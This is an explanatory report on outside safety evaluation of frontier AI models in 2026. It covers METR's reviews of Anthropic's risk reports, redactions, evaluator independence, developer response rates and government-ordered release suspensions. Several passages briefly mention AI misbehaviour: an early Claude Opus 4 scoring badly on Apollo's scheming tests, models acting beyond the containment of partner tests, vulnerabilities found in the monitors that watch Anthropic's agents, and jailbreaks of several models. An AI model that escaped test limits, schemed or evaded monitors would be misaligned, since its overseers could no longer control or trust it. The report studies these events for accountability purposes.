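Unrealistic tests can also distort bad results. Anthropic noted that Apollo's scenarios for Claude Opus 4 used toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", which made the absolute level of risk uncertain. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may misbehave because it is playing a role. But this doesn't explain why the early snapshot of Opus 4 behaved so much worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, a difference Anthropic called "highly concerning".

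Evaluators need access to the model's reasoning to see any of this. An evaluator who saw only GPT-5.5's answers would have recorded a nearly perfect score. OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo access to the reasoning since GPT-5.

### Why developers limit access

Charnock and colleagues describe two main reasons why companies limit outside evaluators' access to their models. One is security. An outsider with detailed access might leak trade secrets or work out the model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. The other reason is staff time, since employees must set up the access, supervise it and answer questions while preparing a launch.

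OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners. Evaluators had to lower the safeguards to measure the models' underlying abilities, and the testers' controls did not contain the resulting behavior. Deeper access therefore requires better containment by evaluators, which small organizations may struggle to afford.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic concluded that an unusually large jump in Mythos Preview's abilities came from human research rather than help from its own AI. It withheld the strongest evidence from the public because the details were "research-sensitive", though it shared more with outside reviewers. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports rely on this kind of access.

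Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can address most of these objections. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, use accounts that expire, or read sensitive documents on site. They propose three levels, which pair black-box, grey-box and white-box access with increasing amounts of information. They think frontier companies could already offer the middle level, which includes further training of the model and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. Developers may weigh the risks differently, since they would bear most of the damage from a leak while the public would gain much of the benefit of a better test.

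A developer can also decline to take part. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AISI did not get to test the model first, although similar American organizations did. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before that report, so the omission may have been an isolated decision by Anthropic.

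## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, but in the same months it gave the non-profit METR unusually deep access to its internal data. METR used that access mainly to check the reasoning in the risk reports Anthropic publishes, which argue that the danger from its models is acceptable. In May 2026 METR found that part of one report did not support its conclusion, and in November that another had understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR's criticism apparently led Anthropic to draft changes to the earlier report, but neither review appears to have changed a release, a safeguard or the way Anthropic uses its models.

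### What a reviewer of an argument can find

In a review, the reviewer starts with a developer's claim, such as that catastrophic risk is very low, and checks whether the evidence supports it. This requires the developer's documents and staff more than the model itself, unlike a test that measures, for example, how many simulated attacks a model completes. For the first review in its series, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. It also used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews.

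A reviewer can notice a scenario the developer overlooked or a number that doesn't match the data, but depends on the developer to share unfavourable data. A review can also find that a conclusion is right even though the argument for it is poor.

METR separated from another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023 and is funded by donations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment from AI companies. It does accept free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text the companies use to set charges.

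### A poor argument for a conclusion METR accepted

The review METR published on 8 May 2026 covered only the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no.

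A single miscounted answer can matter when few people reply to a survey. Suppose Anthropic asked ten researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague, and nine said no while the tenth left the question blank. Reporting that all ten said no would hide the possibility that the tenth had doubts.

METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument covered AI taking over research completely, but not AI greatly speeding up research before then. A model could fail every test of whether it can replace researchers and still double the pace at which they build more powerful models.

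METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. Such evidence can help confirm that a released model is safe, but it would come too late to stop the release of a dangerous one.

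METR wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a case that drew on the survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had recommended that Anthropic report evidence beyond the survey, but the underlying data stayed private. METR at first wrote on its web page that it expected Anthropic to publish a report resembling the revised one. A later version of the page (METR, 2026) omits that statement and still directs readers to the original review. It is therefore uncertain whether even the correction to the survey reached the public report.

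Any revision came too late to affect the launch of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff had also been using a more capable model, Mythos Preview, since February, and METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 and less capable models did not cover it.

### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

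On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. By then Anthropic had also signed a White House accord that promised outside evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

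METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. METR takes no payment, and under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

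Anthropic had more control over METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation, published six weeks earlier, than a right to redact gives a company. METR (2026) drafted that summary under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final wording. A right to redact lets a company remove facts from a report, but the reviewer still writes the conclusions. The Mythos 5.1 evaluation was also shallower. METR could use the model for ten business days, but it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

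### The estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster the company was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, beginning two months before Anthropic announced the new access.

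Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not ask to.

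The public part of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
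| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, which also uses unpublished evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% range in the main analysis covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public evidence therefore shows that progress probably sped up, but it is too imprecise to establish a doubling. Most of METR's team concluded that there was a doubling after seeing non-public data, though some disagreed.

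The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which software can grade. METR said Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated, which would make the recent pace look faster. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

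Anthropic employees who answered informal polls on Slack thought, on average, that the strongest model available inside the company sped up their individual work roughly twelvefold. In November, METR called this very loose evidence and left the alarming figure out of its estimate. An employee who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run. METR had been similarly cautious in May, when its doubts about a staff survey weakened a reassuring argument.

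### The early-warning threshold

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with Anthropic's 14 August report on the models it had by 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The threshold appears to be the one for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. A small difference in the estimated speed can therefore determine whether Anthropic has met its own threshold.

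In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR could also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two times, and Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

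The public wording was defensible if the true figure was 1.97, but it did not show how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. METR found this omission by comparing the public report with the internal one, which is the kind of check that Brundage and colleagues expect from an audit at their second level of assurance. An outsider could not have found it by testing the models.

Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment or see its unredacted version, went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. Anthropic had just said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The two positions are close, since METR's own range runs from well below a doubling to well above one.

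### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both documents. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did not redact METR's highest-level conclusions.

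A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, it includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. These omissions matter most for METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which readers have to take largely on trust. They can partly check the estimate of past progress against the benchmark scores. METR acknowledged that the redactions left the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

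METR's published work with Anthropic had not previously included redactions on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions.

Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, gave the same reason, according to Brinsa. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The commercial and safety reasons for secrecy are hard to separate, because a method that speeds up research is a trade secret, and publishing it might also spread the acceleration that worries METR. But Anthropic could use the same reasons to withhold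 embarrassing evidence, and no outsider other than METR can tell how often it did.

Anthropic also narrowed the work partway through. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Amodei's September essay had presented embedded evaluators as part of a renewed effort on safety, and this check could have shown whether the company had committed resources to that effort.

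### What changed at Anthropic

The reviews came too late to influence the releases they concerned. METR published its opinion of the July models 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously would have in 32. METR thought a threshold had plausibly been crossed, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have delayed a model or limited its internal use in response.

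The August report discussed how much AI was speeding up research, which METR had criticized the February report for overlooking. METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic had another reason to discuss the speedup, because its July 2026 safety policy set a threshold for it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review of the section on that risk appeared on 20 October, so it cannot have caused the increase.

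The clearest effect on a safeguard came from testing one directly. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which METR (2026) reports have since been fixed. None of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR and Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI, which says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. Such exercises give engineers specific flaws to fix, whereas a company can respond to criticism of its argument by improving only the argument.

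### The dispute over METR's independence

Four days after Amodei's essay, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check on the company and could not do the job Amodei had described.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is socially too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR is small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and that its finances are too close to Anthropic's, because free tokens can be worth millions of dollars and some of METR's funding traces back to investors in the company. Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any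 time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

The essay gives no example of a finding that METR softened, and it concedes that METR is professional and candid. It also admits that some of its claims about funding are guesses. Its objection about power is better supported, and Anthropic later confirmed it by dropping the compute check and redacting so much of the evidence. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

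Two days after Gyges's post, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations took a more hopeful view in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades and, in a personal capacity, a member of METR's policy staff. They wanted all frontier companies to embed evaluators, on five conditions that the later work at Anthropic met only in part:

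| Condition in the letter | METR's work at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest | METR controlled its methods and conclusions and took no cash, but used free tokens |
| Several organizations take part, and disagreements become public | SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators; METR reported that its own team disagreed |
| Methods and findings are public, with redactions limited in time and purpose | METR disclosed the redactions, which covered most of its best evidence |
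| Companies cannot retaliate, and funding survives an unflattering result | Donors fund METR, but Anthropic controls its access |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic gave extensive data and interviews, but could decline requests |

The letter would allow redactions that protect intellectual property, so Anthropic's redactions might qualify if they had an expiry date. Outsiders could then check METR's judgment once the details were no longer valuable to rivals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) proposes that Congress demand the full report, which would be quicker.

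Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have answered Gyges directly. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, and called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. By that account, Gyges is mainly disputing Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors. But METR's role has grown since, and the disclaimer applies less well to a six-person team inside Anthropic than to those pilots.

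METR has also responded by disclosing its conflicts of interest. It said in November that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk of bias, but future evaluators could still be offered jobs by the company they are assessing.

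METR's November findings are only weak evidence of its independence. METR publicly contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's August report, but Amodei had been warning about the same acceleration since September, and a company about to sell shares has little reason to fear a report that its research is going twice as fast. The abandoned check on computing power might have tested METR's independence better, because an unfavourable result would have cast doubt on Anthropic's commitment to safety.

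## How often frontier developers respond to outside findings

METR's reviews concerned a single developer. In November 2026, four researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, published a count covering frontier developers in general. They identified 179 serious findings by outsiders and found no public record that the developer had taken a specific and proportionate step in response to 154 of them (86%). The figure measures only what companies disclose, so the share of findings they acted on could be much higher. Critics of outside evaluation also complain that even well-run tests can help a developer justify a release.

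### How the researchers counted

The Belfer Center researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Many such findings give a developer nothing to fix, for example when a test only measures how well a model writes code.

From this list, the researchers kept 211 adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

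Using the developers' frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant. It probably also excludes most findings about bias or privacy, because the frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks. The count therefore reveals little about how frontier developers respond to the kind of fault Gender Shades found.

To count as a response, a change had to be specific, publicly credited to the outside finding and proportionate to the risk. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had such a response.

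Some of the cases already described show how the definition works. The last column applies it to the public facts and is not the researchers' own coding:

| Outside finding | What became public | Would it count as a response? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI credited AISI and described changes to settings, enforcement and classifiers | Yes |
| CAISI's two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI credited CAISI and reported a fix within one business day | Yes |
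| AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI reported several updates, but AISI could not verify the final version | Probably, because the definition doesn't require a successful retest |
| Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic described changes to training, but said its staff had already seen most of the problems | Doubtful, because Anthropic did not credit Apollo with the repair |
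| METR's vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents | METR reported that some had since been fixed | Not on METR's word alone |

In the Apollo and METR cases, faults disappeared without a response that the study would count. A company can also get credit for a repair that nobody outside it has confirmed, as the GPT-5.5 case shows.

The researchers also documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

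### How far private fixes could change the result

The study found "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. Companies may have acted without publishing anything, so the study does not show that they ignore 86% of serious findings.

Companies may have good reason not to disclose a fix, since describing a repaired jailbreak may help attackers find a similar one. A company may also describe its practice only in general terms. For example, OpenAI's statement that it reproduces, fixes and retests every reported jailbreak could cover many of the 154 findings, but the statement doesn't identify any of them.

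If developers privately fixed a third of the 154 silent cases, about 51, the number of responses would rise from 25 to 76 and the response rate from 14% to 42%. The next table varies that assumption and adds two others. All three are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the true numbers.

| Assumption | Responses | Findings | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only documented responses are real | 25 | 179 | 14% |
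| The researchers wrongly rejected 15 responses | 40 | 179 | 22% |
| 40 of the silent findings concerned retired models and needed no response | 25 | 139 | 18% |
| Developers privately fixed a third of the silent cases | 76 | 179 | 42% |
| Developers privately fixed half of the silent cases | 102 | 179 | 57% |
| 40 findings needed no response, and developers privately fixed a third of the other 114 | 63 | 139 | 45% |

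The public record sets a minimum for the response rate but no useful maximum, because developers could have fixed problems privately. If they had quietly dealt with 65 of the 154, they would have responded to a majority of the findings, and in principle they could have dealt with all of them. Errors in coding, or findings about old models, would have to be very common to change the result.

Some findings probably concerned models that their developers were about to withdraw, since developers replace models within months and the study covers three and a half years. Not responding to such a finding is excusable only if the replacement model lacked the same flaw. Developers also had less time to respond to recent findings. A report from August 2026 came at most about three and a half months before the study appeared on 18 November, and a thorough repair can take longer than that.

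Several steps in the coding depend on judgment, especially whether a response was proportionate. If an evaluator shows that a model will help plan a cyberattack and the developer blocks only the exact prompts in the report, one coder might see a new safeguard and another a superficial fix. Setting the risk criteria in advance reduces the temptation to adjust them to the results. But the researchers have a known position. Casper was a lead author of the paper arguing that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and he co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which urges developers to host continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A second team could check the coding by classifying a sample of the findings without seeing the first team's answers.

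Confidentiality keeps findings as well as fixes from the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that evaluators who test an OpenAI model before release work under a non-disclosure agreement and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators who independently test a released model can publish without approval.

The companies have sought similar control over evaluators who work inside them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say in what these evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide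 for themselves what to publish, but that it approves reports by new ones. OpenAI replied that it usually removes secret details and does not want to approve whole reports.

The Belfer count omits findings that never become public, which could bias the result in either direction. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed private reports in 2025, and developers are most likely to fix problems when they cooperate this closely with outside testers. The count would understate developers' responsiveness if it missed many such findings, and overstate it if it missed embarrassing findings that developers buried and never fixed.

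The study shows that in about six of seven cases, outsiders who publish a serious finding cannot tell from the public record whether the developer did anything specific about it. A business that wants to build on the model cannot tell either. A developer could fix this with little effort by listing each outside finding with its date, the action taken and whether the evaluator had retested the product, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker. The researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

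### Who pays for outside evaluations

Developers run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that carried it out and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal, and the other 166 or so average roughly two per system card. These counts give an automated test the same weight as a month of expert attacks, so they don't measure how much either influenced a release.

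The same outside evaluators appear repeatedly. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships with OpenAI on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and with Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5. METR also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR and Apollo were among four embedded assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Experienced evaluators can compare developers with one another, but if a few groups do most of the work, a blind spot in their methods affects the whole industry.

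The mapping study finds that funding is also concentrated, with a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing more often than they would if money were spread among evaluators at random. Some evaluators receive money from developers they help evaluate. The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true network may be larger.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that letting developers choose and pay their evaluators encourages leniency, the same risk that arose with HireVue's auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules out payment that depends on the findings but not fixed fees, and an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still want the developer to hire it again.

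Philanthropic money avoids that problem but may come from people with a stake in AI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between AI companies, charities and the forum's twelve member organizations. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up evaluators, with staff moving between all three. He asks how the public would view an environmental inspector with the same ties to BP and Shell. These links are a fair reason to doubt that evaluators are independent, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

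The forum has written an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Such offers do occur, as when Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

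Evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have paid for much AI safety research, have also become a political issue. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for these ties. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, expects opponents of regulation to use them against evaluators who advise on policy. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses selling a technical service, and that government institutes and civil society groups, which have no stake in the evaluation industry, decide where to use that service.

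Government funding doesn't guarantee independence either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US Commerce Department's AI centre, formally an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared assessment fund. If the fund chose the evaluators, a company could not punish a critical one by hiring someone else. The company could still give that evaluator less access next time, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not protect against this. A shared fund would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access.

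### Whether evaluations give cover to releases

Some critics who want much tighter limits on AI think that outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a test can restrain a developer only if the developer has to act on a bad result, and under voluntary arrangements the developer decides whether to act. But the developer can immediately use a good result by citing it in the system card as outside support for the release.

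The industry's own descriptions give this argument some support. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI lists protection against blind spots among the benefits, but also says it invites outside experts partly to foster trust in its own evaluations. Both aims are legitimate, but a process designed to confirm claims will reassure people even when it had little chance of proving them wrong.

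The critics' second objection is that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Many leading AI researchers have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and the critics think a company that wants to continue despite those warnings should have to show that its work is safe. With evaluations, the company can proceed until someone else, often with little time and limited access, demonstrates a specific danger. Failing to find a danger proves little, and UK AISI accepts that its evaluations cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe.

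Critics also worry that evaluations draw money and skilled people away from campaigning for binding limits, and that evaluators who need a company's permission to do their work have a reason to avoid antagonizing it. Even accurate results can mislead if officials relax because this year's model can't do something that next year's model will.

People who defend evaluations reply that a legislature that wants to restrict dangerous models has to define the danger and find someone able to measure it, which is easier if methods and trained staff already exist. Published results also give journalists, customers and campaigners something specific to press a company about, as the audits of face recognition did before the protests of 2020. Where the law allows a product by default, anyone who wants a restriction already has to persuade lawmakers that it is needed, so defenders argue that evaluators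 did not create this burden of proof and that their findings help the public meet it.

The Belfer figures partly support both sides. Policy uptake for 40 findings is evidence that published tests reach policymakers, which would be harder if evaluators had kept their results private or run no tests. But one binding action in more than three years is a small benefit to weigh against the reassurance that evaluations may have provided. The count may miss some of the benefit, because later laws may draw on earlier findings without citing them.

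The objection is strongest for a short, favourable summary that the developer edits and publishes itself. It is weaker for a report with full methods and adverse scores, which a developer would struggle to use as an endorsement. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits can serve their purpose only if the evaluations behind them are technically rigorous and built into decision-making. Researchers could test the critics' claim by checking whether developers cite reassuring outside results in system cards more often than they publicly act on adverse ones.

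Illinois and the European Union have rules on outside audits or testing, and California passed its own frontier AI law in 2025, so critics have sometimes overstated their case in claiming that no regulation gives evaluations force. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows that much still depends on how California implements its law.

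## Government power over model releases in 2026

Outside evaluators can report a dangerous flaw in a frontier model, but they cannot take the model off the market, as the US government did in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an export control order led the company to switch the model off for every customer. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI postponed the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither the order nor the request was based on a law about AI releases. The European Union has been able to enforce such a law since August, and several competing bills in Congress would create one in the United States.

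### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Fable 5 had more outside testing than most models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

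The Amazon researchers found only that their method could get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon was an interested party, since it sells access to Claude through its cloud service and was a partner in Anthropic's security programme.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export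 controls.

On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the one working demonstration. If so, the method gave attackers no abilities they couldn't already get from other models.

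Anthropic still trained a new classifier to screen requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play the finding down. The government has not given its own account. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) complains that officials didn't explain why they lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safe. Outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted to a minor flaw or knew something it didn't publish.

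The link between the finding and the response is much clearer here than in most of the cases the Belfer Center counted. Anthropic names the Amazon report, describes a specific repair and says that CAISI retested it. But Anthropic thought the flaw was minor, and would probably not have withdrawn the model if the government had not used a power designed for another purpose.

The earlier testing did little to protect the company. One part of the government had helped test the safeguards, but within days of the launch another part acted on a single report about them. Sexton notes that Amazon's warning went to officials who had taken no part in the government's evaluations.

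Anthropic's strongest objection is that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company does accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair process based on technical facts. Two days before the order, it had asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

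With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first of these. A shared scale would help officials treat similar flaws alike, but companies whose own models will be rated on it are writing the first draft.

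### GPT-5.6 and a request that OpenAI did not refuse

The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first because the government had requested it. The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

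The limited launch followed on 26 June. Officials approved around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. They decided case by case, on criteria that TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* calls unclear. The TechSpot article says the aim was to let American intelligence agencies look for threats before hostile users could reach the model.

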